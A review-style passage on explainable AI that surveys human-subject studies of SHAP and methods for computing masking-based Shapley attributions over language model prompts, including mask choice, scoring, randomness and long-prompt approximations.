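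*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.1-8B to answer 350 questions, each with a passage that contained the answer, and tested how highly each explanation method ranked the answer's words. On a scale where 1 is perfect, random scores got 0.113. AtMan, which suppresses the model's attention to parts of the input and measures the effect, got 0.315, and AttnLRP, which traces the output back through the network, got 0.565. AtMan also did much worse than AttnLRP on a removal test. A reader would find the answer in the passage, but the model may have already learned it during training.

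The standard of correctness is weaker still in *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026), where SHAP loses to a new method based on a model's hidden states. The "ground truth" comes from another model, GPT-4.1, which ranked important words for each label. Human annotators broadly agreed with those rankings, so the comparison has the same weakness as the pointing game. It rewards explanations that look right to people, whether or not the model being explained used those words.

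Planting a cue in the data can rule out memory as a source of correct answers. In a text version of their test, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Because the labels were random, neither the meaning of a review nor anything a model remembered about beer could predict them. Their classifier, a small network with an attention layer, could therefore reach its accuracy of over 97% only by using the articles. Some researchers read attention weights as explanations, but the articles received 8.6% of the total weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words.

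## Studies of people who use SHAP

An explanation can match a model well and still not help the person reading it. Researchers have tested whether people agree with SHAP values, understand them, and make better decisions with them, and the answers to these three questions differ.

### Sharing credit in two small cases

Lundberg and Lee reported the first evidence in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They asked online workers to divide the credit for an outcome in two cases simple enough to understand completely. The first case was a sickness score that is 5 for a person with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a person with both, and 0 for a person with neither. Thirty people divided the 2 points of a patient with both symptoms between the fever and the cough. In the second case, 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly.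 The size of the prize depended on the highest of those three numbers.

Each symptom adds 5 points if it comes first and takes away 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 1. In the prize case, the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Either of the first two men could have won $4 alone, so they share that equally, and the first man gets the remaining $1.

The most common answer in each group agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, which traces a neural network's output back to its inputs. Lundberg and Lee presented this as support for their uniqueness theorem. They assumed that a good explanation should match the explanations of people who understand the model.

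The sickness case is weak support because any rule that splits the total equally gives each symptom 1 point. The prize case is a better test, since an equal split would pay the man who got nothing right. But the most common answer alone doesn't show how many people gave a different one.

At most, then, the axioms fit many people's sense of a fair division, which is different from helping people understand a complex model. The participants worked out the scores from rules they knew, whereas someone using SHAP has to infer the rules from the scores. A patient who saw +1 for the cough would probably expect the sickness score to fall once the cough was gone, but it would rise from 2 to 5.

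### Judging whether a prediction is right

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) tested whether SHAP helps people decide which of a model's alerts are real, as fraud analysts and doctors often have to do. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, they gave 102 students on a machine-learning course ten cases in which a model had predicted that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students judged each case from the person's details and the model's confidence score, then again with a SHAP plot added.

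The students were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. Weerts and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in either direction. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect. However, each case had only five features, so the students may not have needed help understanding them. People who have already given an answer may also be reluctant to change it.

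A second experiment avoided both problems. Its 57 participants were mostly graduate students with a basic knowledge of SHAP, and its model used 13 features to predict whether pupils would pass mathematics. Each participant saw a given pupil only once, either with SHAP or without. Again, SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that SHAP halved the odds of a correct answer or more than doubled them.

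The plots did change what people thought about. For one pupil, 11 of 29 participants who had a SHAP plot mentioned absences, compared with 2 of 20 who didn't. But drawing attention to a feature helps people judge a prediction only if the feature indicates whether the prediction is right, and a feature can have a large effect on a wrong prediction too.

Unlike the two earlier experiments, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) included professionals. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from four public datasets and one set of real transactions. Participants reviewed some cases with no explanation and others with one of eight kinds of Shapley values, which differed in what replaced the hidden features. For all eight kinds, the screen showed the model's score, a bar chart of the values and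 short written reasons.

The table gives odds ratios for accuracy, confidence and clarity, where 1 means no difference. Accuracy and confidence are compared with cases without an explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation. The last column is a deletion score like the one Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE. Lower scores are better.

| What replaces hidden features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Deletion score |
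|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.19 |
| Any value in the range, equally likely | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Draws of whole cases from the data | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Separate draw for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.16 |
| Conditional draws | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.16 |
| Altered cases with a chosen output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.20 |
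| Real cases with a chosen output | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.18 |

None of the eight reliably improved accuracy. The standard errors in that column are about 0.2, so any one of the eight could still modestly help or harm accuracy. Accuracy depended much more on how wrong the model's score was. Explanations with a zero baseline made the median review 16% longer.

The zero baseline had the best deletion score and the worst rating for clarity. More generally, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that good results on the standard numerical tests were not associated with higher clarity or confidence. Removal tests are still worth keeping, but a developer can't use them to choose the explanation that analysts will understand best.

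### Trust and confidence

Confidence rose even though accuracy didn't. The increase was largest with conditional draws, where the odds of a higher confidence rating were 1.58 times those without an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Their data don't directly show that SHAP made people accept more wrong predictions, but an analyst who feels more confident in a wrong decision may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

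Many studies of clinicians measure only trust. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that reports combining SHAP with text from a language model increased their trust in predictions about heartbeats. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper calls this formative feedback, not clinical validation. Such ratings would be just as high if the reports were persuasive but wrong.

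Small samples are normal in this field. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 studies of systems that support clinical decisions. Over 80% of the studies used methods that explain an already trained model, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. A sample of that size may be enough to learn what clinicians dislike about a plot, but it can rarely detect a small change in diagnostic accuracy.

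*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review in which explanations increased clinicians' trust when they were clear and relevant, but had no effect or reduced it when they were confusing or poorly matched to the task. More trust is only an improvement if the model is reliable. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which people's explainability ratings correlated strongly with their trust but only modestly with their accuracy. It also cites a study of stock price predictions in which explanations did help people judge whether the outputs were correct, so the null results for SHAP don't extend to every task and every kind of explanation.

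### Data scientists who misread the plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied people who build models. They compared the SHAP software with a tool for generalized additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate function of each feature. A GAM needs no attribution method, because one can plot each function directly.

Researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with census data, five using SHAP and six using the GAM tool. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool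 "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. They showed about half of them plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't completely ignored what the plots showed. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions, and they didn't rate the model as significantly less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants gave it a favourable deployment rating.

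Participants also had to say what the axes of the plots meant. For plots of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the axis that showed the scores, and 54.6% didn't understand it at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine users of both tools, but SHAP users made more mistakes than GAM users on questions about what the plots showed. The two tools explained different models, so part of that gap could come from the models, although they were almost equally accurate.

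Kumar and colleagues argue that such misuse is likely because there is no standard way to turn Shapley values into a statement about how a model behaves, so developers rely on their own idea of what the values mean. Kumar and colleagues also cite fieldwork in a corporate data science team, where managers judged a model useful because its list of important features matched their business intuition. This match is some evidence for the model, but the managers could not tell whether the features affected the predictions in a sensible way.

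### Predicting what the model will do

The results are more favourable when people are asked to predict the model's output, which is closer to what SHAP measures. Weerts and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Štrumbelj and Kononenko in which explanations of this kind significantly improved people's predictions of what a model would do.

People who can predict a model's outputs may still not know when to overrule it. In a 2018 study quoted by Kumar and colleagues, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a simple model with all its workings visible. These participants predicted the model's outputs better than others did, but they were no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The study didn't use SHAP, but a SHAP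 plot also adds numbers to a screen that already shows the case and the prediction.

### Who uses SHAP in organizations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organizations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Around 30 interviewees described how their organizations had used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were engineers checking their own models before release. The people affected by a model's decisions mostly didn't see the explanations.

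At one company that worked with lenders, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values before a credit model went into use, to check that the model relied on the same features as a person would. The company preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's explanations often went against human intuition. Lundberg and Lee also assumed in 2017 that good explanations agree with human intuition. This assumption is harder to defend for a complex credit model, because a faithful explanation ought to look strange if the model has learned something foolish.

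Some of the other checks were weak too. Bhatt and colleagues list eight uses of explanations. In three of them (loan repayment, insurance risk and malicious reviews), the organization evaluated its explanations by completeness (the efficiency axiom), which Shapley values satisfy by definition. This check can confirm that the software's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't test whether the loan officers understood the result.

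These interviews are several years old, and most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group concerned with good practice, so they can't show how common SHAP is across industry today. But they suggest one reason SHAP caught on before there was much evidence that it improved decisions. An engineer looking for a bug, unlike a rejected applicant, can follow up a suspicious score by running more tests, so a hint is useful to the engineer even if it is sometimes wrong.

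### Is the presentation to blame?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that these studies tested charts and inexperienced readers, and that the values themselves may be fine. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) provides some evidence for this. It compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a leave-one-out method, among members of the public and medical students. Both groups at first appeared to understand and trust the leave-one-out explanations more. Once the researchers accounted for format, the only remaining difference was between leave-one-out scores in text and SHAP values in a chart, which suggests that people mostly preferred text.

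Experience seems to help. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, people who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This is a correlation from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned in advance, but it is what one would expect if people misread the plots because they lacked skill.

There is less evidence that training solves this problem. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a scheduling system that nurses used after an hour of training. Of 156 nurses, 82 regularly looked at the SHAP explanations, and those who looked more often were more satisfied. The study didn't check whether they read the explanations correctly, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. Kaur and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial, but most still couldn't describe the axes.

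Oliveira e Silva and colleagues kept the screen the same and changed only the baseline, which replaces the hidden features. The odds of a "clear" rating still ranged from 0.57 to 1.52, so presentation can't account for all of their results. The SHAP values matter to readers too, and a designer who improves the chart but keeps an unsuitable baseline has fixed only part of the problem.

The reply is weakest for questions that the values don't answer. No label or training can make the +1 for a cough show what happens when the cough goes away. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, most participants thought SHAP gave an excellent quick overview. Eight wanted to combine several types of explanation. One suggested showing SHAP by default, with a link to counterfactual explanations, which describe how the prediction would change if the patient's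 details were different.

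## Applying masking to language model prompts

The SHAP plots in these studies were for models that turn a fixed list of features into a single output. A language model takes free text as input and generates text that may differ from run to run. To compute attributions for a prompt, an analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a feature, how to mask it, how to score the answer and how to handle randomness. Each decision changes the value function and therefore the attributions.

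### Choosing the features

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hiding a single token can corrupt the text around it. *TabSHAP* (Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi, 2026) explains a language model's classifications of table rows written as text, such as "age:50 workclass:private". A field like "Age: 50" can take up four tokens, and hiding only the "5" leaves an age of 0. TabSHAP therefore keeps or removes each field as a whole.

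Masking whole sentences suits a maths problem or a set of instructions, and masking whole documents suits an answer based on search results. *MaxShapley* (2025), for example, divides credit for a generated answer among its source documents. Larger units leave far fewer coalitions to sample, but they give less detail. If a prompt includes the sentence "The drug is not safe for children", a sentence-level score can't show that "not" decided the answer.

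Some parts of the prompt usually stay unmasked. Chaudhary and colleagues never hide the instruction. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images, and they hide only the image and the question. An instruction such as "respond only with True or False" may strongly affect the output, but it gets no score because it is present in every coalition, including the empty one.

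### Four ways to hide a word

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses the example "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. An analyst could hide "green" in four ways.

| Method | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Deletion | He is a hand |
| Placeholder | He is a (mask symbol) hand |
| Blocked attention | He is a green hand, but no other token can read "green" |
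| Replacement text | He is a new hand |

Deleting part of a prompt shifts every later word and can change the meaning of what remains, as it does here. The 2026 paper on prompt sensitivity uses a mask symbol instead and states that this avoids out-of-distribution artifacts, which is plausible only if the model has learned to treat the symbol as a gap. Other researchers use a symbol that already has another purpose. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses the padding token, and Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, replace whole sentences with the token that normally marks the end of a text.

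A placeholder can also be ordinary words. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) studies simulated survey respondents, each described in a prompt by a list of attributes. It compares deleting the three most influential attributes with marking them "not recorded". The leading remaining attribute had, on average over 15 outcomes, 26.1% of the positive Shapley contributions after deletion and 27.0% after "not recorded", so the choice made little difference to this share.

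Blocking attention hides a token inside the model by setting the weight that other tokens give it to zero. Attention is how a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, builds up each token's meaning from other tokens. If the block applies in every layer, the result is the same as deleting the token, except that the remaining tokens keep their positions. A partial block can let information about the hidden token through. For example, if the block applies only to the answer's attention to "not" in "not good", the meaning of "good" may already include information from "not", which can then reach the answer.

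Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested six ways of hiding an image by comparing each with leaving the image out. On 100 questions, they measured the difference in the model's answers by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Blocked attention came closest, at 0.37. The other five, which included average values, black or grey patches and blurring, ranged from 1.38 to 3.27. But all six ranked the questions similarly on a summary score of how much the model relied on text, and their rank correlations with blocked attention were at least 0.947. An analyst who needs only that ranking can probably use any of them.

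The positions that blocking preserves can also affect the results. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) measured how much one text reveals about another, using 325 sets of texts. For one of the sources, the estimate was 0.84 bits per token with deletion and 6.68 with blocked attention. The paper attributes the difference to the hidden tokens, which still took up positions and so shifted the text that followed. It recommends deletion for independent sources and blocking for conversations, where deleting one speaker's messages would alter the model's internal states for all the replies.

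Replacement text can come from a person or from another model. ReAGent, one of the methods that Walker and Ewetz test, fills each gap with a smaller language model's predictions so that the prompt stays natural. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead removes a token's information from the probability of the response. In principle, this means averaging over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by how likely each one is given the rest of the prompt. This averaging is the text version of the conditional value function, and it shares the drawback that a word can get credit for what it implies about other words.

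### Turning an answer into a number

The most common score is the probability of the answer that the model gave to the full prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give the logarithm of this probability as an example of what an analyst might measure. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) writes it as a sum over the answer's tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

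log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(yₜ | prompt, earlier answer tokens).

To score a masked prompt, the analyst attaches the original answer and reads off the probability of each answer token. Petsiuk and colleagues scored caption words the same way when they applied RISE to images. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues point out that a single run gives the probabilities at every position. Attaching a 50-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt therefore makes each run only 5% longer.

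For a classifier, Chaudhary and colleagues add up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "yes", then compare the resulting class probabilities with those for the full prompt:

v(S) = 1 − JSD(full, S) / ln 2.

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and never exceeds ln 2. This score falls whenever the probabilities change, in either direction. Suppose the full prompt gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7. Hiding one field might lower it to 0.6, and hiding another might raise it to 0.8. Both fields would look helpful, because leaving either one visible keeps the output closer to the original.

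TabSHAP's scores also aren't quite Shapley values, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe the method as a proxy for them. For each field, TabSHAP averages v over randomly sampled coalitions that include the field and subtracts the average over those that don't. It samples most coalitions uniformly, so this difference is closer to the Banzhaf value than to the Shapley value. It then subtracts the lowest score from every score and rescales the results to sum to 1. The lowest-scoring field therefore always gets zero, and a field with no effect gets a positive score if any other field's raw score was negative.

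If a service returns only text, the analyst can have the model write a new answer for each coalition and compare it with the original. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) converts both answers to vectors with a sentence-embedding model and takes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. This measure favors answers on the same topic, so "the patient has flu" and "the patient does not have flu" may get a high score even though they contradict each other.

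A second language model could judge the new answers instead. *MaxShapley* reports that judging a full new answer for every set of sources makes the attributions less stable. Its method splits the displayed answer into key points, has a model rate how well each source supports each point, and calculates every coalition's score from those ratings. This takes less computation and is more stable, but it doesn't test what the answering model does without a source, and a source can support a point that the model took from somewhere else.

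### What earlier answer tokens give away

Keeping the original answer fixed avoids comparing different texts, but the answer can reveal information that was masked in the prompt. For example, given the prompt "Ana has 3 apples. She buys 4 more. She gives 2 away. How many are left?", the model answers "3 + 4 = 7, and 7 − 2 = 5."

Suppose the analyst hides the first sentence. The probability of "3", the first token of the answer, might fall from 0.9 to 0.1. But the attached answer still contains the "3" and, later, the "7", so the model can predict the final "5" from "7 − 2 =" with almost no loss of confidence. The first sentence therefore gets a score near zero for the "5", although the model could not have worked out the result without it.

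Masking the first sentence does lower the log-probability of the whole answer, but only where the "3" first appears. The rest of the calculation also depends on that number but adds nothing to the first sentence's score. As the model reasons longer before answering, it copies more of the prompt into its own text, and the final answer seems to depend less on the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz correct for this by also measuring how each part of the answer depends on earlier parts. They set negative influences to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1, and multiply influences along each path back to the prompt. In the apples example, suppose the step "3 + 4 = 7" depends equally on the first two sentences, and "7 − 2 = 5" depends equally on that step and the third sentence. The influences on the final step are then as follows.

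| Sentence | Direct influence | Total influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ana has 3 apples | 0 | 1/4 |
| She buys 4 more | 0 | 1/4 |
| She gives 2 away | 1/2 | 1/2 |

They tested this method, called CAGE, on maths questions with irrelevant sentences mixed in. They measured coverage, the proportion of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution. The direct scores above would have a coverage of 0, because all the attribution goes to the third sentence, and the corrected scores would have a coverage of 1. With sentence masking, coverage on four models rose from 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44.

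That is a large gain, though more than half of the relevant sentences still fell outside the range. Using this measure also means assuming that each relevant sentence should get about the same credit. CAGE helped gradient-based methods less, and coverage fell slightly in 3 of the 20 comparisons. A drawback of setting negative influences to zero is that a sentence gets no score for making a step less likely.

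Generating a new answer for each coalition avoids the leak, because the model never receives text that it wrote while the hidden sentence was in the prompt, but it also makes the answers random. Sometimes the analyst wants a fixed answer. *Tracing the Evidence*, for example, keeps the generated tokens because they are the reasoning it sets out to explain. One-word answers have no earlier tokens that could leak the hidden sentence, which is one reason experiments often use them.

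### Random answers and the axioms

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. The same coalition can therefore get a different score each time. Naudot and colleagues analyse how this affects the Shapley axioms.

A prompt might list a fever and a cough and ask for a diagnosis. Each answer's score is its similarity to the diagnosis the model gives for the full list. The scores here are invented, as if the model had been asked twice.

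| Symptoms kept | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| fever | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| cough | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose the software uses the first run for the fever and queries the model again for the cough.

- fever: ½ (0.7 − 0.2) + ½ (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.55
- cough: ½ (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.35

These sum to 0.90, but the total to explain is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.80, so efficiency fails. In the proof of efficiency, the score for "fever" appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Here that score is 0.7 in one place and 0.5 in the other, so half of the difference, 0.10, is left over.

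Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it. The fever gets 0.55 and the cough 0.25 if the first run's answers are stored, and they get 0.45 and 0.35 if the second run's are. Both pairs sum to 0.80, but they are Shapley values of two different tables of answers, and a rerun with an empty store could replace one pair with the other. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers may make the model look less random than it is in use.

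Efficiency still holds on average with fresh answers. The expected attributions sum to the expected score of the full prompt minus that of the empty one, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In the example, if the two runs are equally likely, the expected values are 0.50 and 0.30. Naudot and colleagues note that averaging several answers per coalition makes the attributions more stable but doesn't restore efficiency if the software draws new answers each time. Storing those averages would make the attributions more stable and also restore efficiency.

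Symmetry and the null player axiom hold only with respect to the measured scores. A symptom gets zero if adding it never changes the measured score. With random answers, that will almost never happen, even for a symptom that has no effect on the model's answer probabilities. Suppose there are four symptoms and each coalition's score varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Shapley value of a symptom with no effect then has a standard deviation of about 0.06 around zero. Storing answers doesn't help, because the coalitions with and without the symptom still have separate random answers.

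Generating fresh answers also takes many model calls. Naudot and colleagues compare both versions with leave-one-out and with a sliding window, which computes Shapley values for a few neighbouring features at a time and keeps everything outside the window. The table gives the number of model calls for ten features. "If measured" means the axiom applies only when the measured scores meet its condition.

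| Method | Calls | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, fresh answers | 10,240 | on average | if measured | if measured |
| Shapley, stored answers | 1,024 | yes | if measured | if measured |
| Window of three features | 64 | no | no | if measured |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | no | if measured | if measured |

Getting fresh answers for each feature takes ten times as many calls but doesn't make any single feature's value more precise, because each value still uses one answer per coalition. It would be better to use the same 10,240 calls to get ten answers for each coalition and store their average.

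The sliding window can mislead even when the model isn't random. With a window of two words, the scores for "not very good" are −4.5 for "not", 1 for "very" and −0.5 for "good". They sum to −4 instead of −1. "Good" gets a negative score because the only window that contains it, "very good", always leaves "not" unmasked.

Naudot and colleagues tested the four methods on gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2. Their prompts listed 4 to 10 symptoms from a public dataset and asked which disease the patient most likely had. They used the Shapley values computed from fresh answers as the standard and measured how closely the other methods' values matched them. As the number of symptoms changed, the Shapley values computed from stored answers matched the standard most consistently, leave-one-out fluctuated, and the three-symptom window was in between. Both Shapley versions' running times grew exponentially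 with the number of symptoms, while the other two methods' running times grew roughly in proportion to it.

This supports reusing stored answers to reduce the number of model calls. But the standard was itself one random draw, so the experiment can't show which method best identified the symptoms the model relied on. Naudot and colleagues also tested only one model, since they meant the experiment mainly to illustrate their theory.

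For short answers, an analyst can avoid most of the randomness by reading the model's probabilities instead of sampling, as Chaudhary and colleagues do. Setting the temperature to zero is less reliable. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which identical inputs to the same model gave different outputs.

### Why masked prompts mislead

Even a precise score may give little information about the original prompt if the model behaves differently on masked text. Herrewijnen and colleagues raised this objection to removal tests, and it also applies to the attributions themselves.

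Deleting a word from a prompt removes its meaning but may also disturb spacing, capitalization or punctuation, so the word's score combines the effects of the lost meaning and the broken text. Words whose removal leaves a fluent sentence therefore tend to score as less important.

Refusals distort the scores in a more regular way. If the prompt lists no symptoms, the model will probably ask for some instead of naming a disease. Suppose any one symptom is enough to get a diagnosis, and getting a diagnosis at all raises the similarity score by 0.3. By symmetry, the Shapley value divides this 0.3 equally among the symptoms, so each of ten symptoms gets 0.03 just for preventing an empty list. Leave-one-out avoids this because it never empties the list.

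When a model can answer a question from memory, masking the same information in the prompt barely changes its output. For example, if a prompt states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and then asks where it is, the statement gets a score of about zero. Someone checking whether the model used its sources could mistake this low score for a fault in the explanation.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues make reliance on memory the quantity to explain. Their value function measures how far the features in S move the answer towards the one that the model would give from the text alone:

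v(S) = KL(text only, nothing kept) − KL(text only, S).

A model that calls bananas "yellow" when the picture shows another color is giving the answer it would give from the text alone. Each question gets one bias score, which combines the average values for text and image features. On pictures that contradict common sense, nine models were right 96% of the time in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias scores and 15% of the time in the tenth with the highest.

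Those pictures make the score look more useful than it is, because they were designed so that the text-only answer is usually wrong. On two sets of ordinary photographs, the score distinguished one model's errors from its correct answers only modestly (0.63 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

Blocking attention keeps the remaining words in their places, but the model still has to process a sentence with a word missing, and it can still refuse or answer from memory. Blocking attention also requires access to the model's internals, and it doesn't guarantee a good explanation, as AtMan's results in the test by Lan and colleagues showed.

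### Training models to read gaps

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) change the model instead of the mask. Hase and colleagues had added masked text to the training of classifiers, whereas this paper builds masking into a language model from the start. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring tokens that a random process has replaced with a mask symbol. The proportion of masked tokens varies from block to block, anywhere between none and all, so the model is trained on many patterns of missing tokens. It learns to treat the symbol as meaning "no information at this position".

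Steerling's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The approach therefore looks practical, but this isn't yet evidence about SHAP or RISE, because Madsen and colleagues explain Steerling's outputs with Integrated Gradients, which moves gradually from the mask symbol to the real word. Training covered the two ends of that path but not the blends in between. SHAP would use only the two ends, so it might suit this model better, but Madsen and colleagues didn't test it.

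Earlier, *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) trained existing models in a similar way by adding masked text during fine-tuning, the final stage of training on a particular task. When given fully masked text, models trained without this step did worse than always guessing the most common class. Adding the step fixed this without reducing accuracy on normal text, although training took roughly twice as long.

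However, a familiar mask symbol isn't necessarily neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added extra mask symbols after the input to LLaDA, another diffusion language model. Performance fell by up to 23 percentage points for the basic version and 27 for the version trained to follow instructions. When repeated full stops were added instead, it fell by at most 3 and 10 points. For a model like this, a mask may also mark a place to fill in, and many masks can draw attention away from the remaining words. In a second model, Dream, masks and full stops had similar effects.

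Masked text also causes problems for surrogate models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains a surrogate to imitate a commercial model, then explains the surrogate. Because masked prompts differ from the surrogate's training data, the method regularly sends some of them to the commercial model and retrains the surrogate on the replies. This keeps the surrogate's behavior close to the commercial model's, but if the commercial model refuses a strange prompt, the surrogate will learn that refusal too.

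### Replacement text and financial language

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, avoid gaps by writing a neutral version of the text. They use the single-baseline form of the Shapley value, so each hidden phrase takes its wording from the neutral version. To explain "The company reported strong earnings", they replace "earnings" with "financial statement" and "strong" with nothing. The attribution of "strong" is then

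½ [f(strong financial statement) − f(financial statement)] + ½ [f(strong earnings) − f(earnings)],

where f is the model's score for the whole sentence with that ending.

They argue that in finance, explanations should agree with what experts know. Under one of their axioms, if a word raises the score compared with its replacement, whatever the other words are, its attribution can't be negative. This holds because the attribution is an average of the word's marginal contributions, which are all zero or more. Strong monotonicity likewise ensures that swapping in a word that raises the score in every context can't lower the attribution.

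The example uses FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, and scores sentiment as the probability of "positive" minus the probability of "negative". A longer version of the sentence, ending in "for this quarter", scored 0.94, and the neutral text scored −0.04. The attributions were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to 0.98, the difference between the two scores.

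The axiom is a sensible requirement for a bank that has to justify a model's output, but the Shapley value isn't the only method that satisfies it. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value do too, because both average the same marginal contributions with nonnegative weights. The axiom is a better argument for replacing hidden words with a single baseline than for drawing them conditional on the words that are kept. With conditional draws, if "strong" often appears next to bad news in the data, keeping it could make the words drawn more negative on average and give "strong" a negative score, even if the word itself always raises the model's output.

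The guarantee also depends on its condition being met. "Strong" helps before "earnings" but probably not before "headwinds", and an analyst can't check every possible sentence. However, the proof for one explanation uses only the masked versions of the sentence being explained. Three phrases produce eight versions, so the analyst can read them all for unnatural wording before trusting the scores.

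## Experiments with long prompts and word interactions

A text with three phrases has eight masked versions, few enough to read them all. A 500-word prompt has more than 10¹⁵⁰, so an analyst can run the model on only a tiny fraction of them and has to assume something about the rest.

*TokenSHAP* (2024) estimates Shapley values for the tokens of a prompt by Monte Carlo sampling, running the model on random subsets of them. It reports closer agreement with human judgments than earlier methods, and better faithfulness and consistency. Agreement with humans is weak evidence of what the model used. Sampling doesn't reduce the number of features, so a 500-token prompt still needs 500 estimates.

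### Assuming that few sentences matter

*ContextCite* (2024) assumes that each sentence of the answer depends on only a few parts of the prompt. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes its procedure as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, such as sentences, and draw random masks that keep each source with a fixed probability.
2. Run the model once for each mask and record the log-odds of the original answer.
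3. Fit a linear surrogate to these values with Lasso, which sets many coefficients to zero.
4. Use each source's coefficient as its score.

If the masks kept each source half the time and Lasso had no penalty, the coefficients would estimate Banzhaf values. The penalty makes it possible to fit the surrogate with fewer masks if most sources have little effect.

The experiment behind this assumption used Llama-3-8B on 1,000 news articles from CNN DailyMail and 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset. The researchers hid one source at a time and counted it as relevant if the probability of an answer sentence changed by a factor of two or more. This leave-one-out test could count two passages as irrelevant if they contain the same fact. The researchers also measured the surrogate's error with different numbers of masks and concluded that a small number is enough.

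Another approach is to start with large features and divide only the important ones. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) introduced this method, called MExGen, and used it to explain DistilBart's summaries of news articles and Flan-T5-Large's answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The paper tested the explanations by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how much the output changed.

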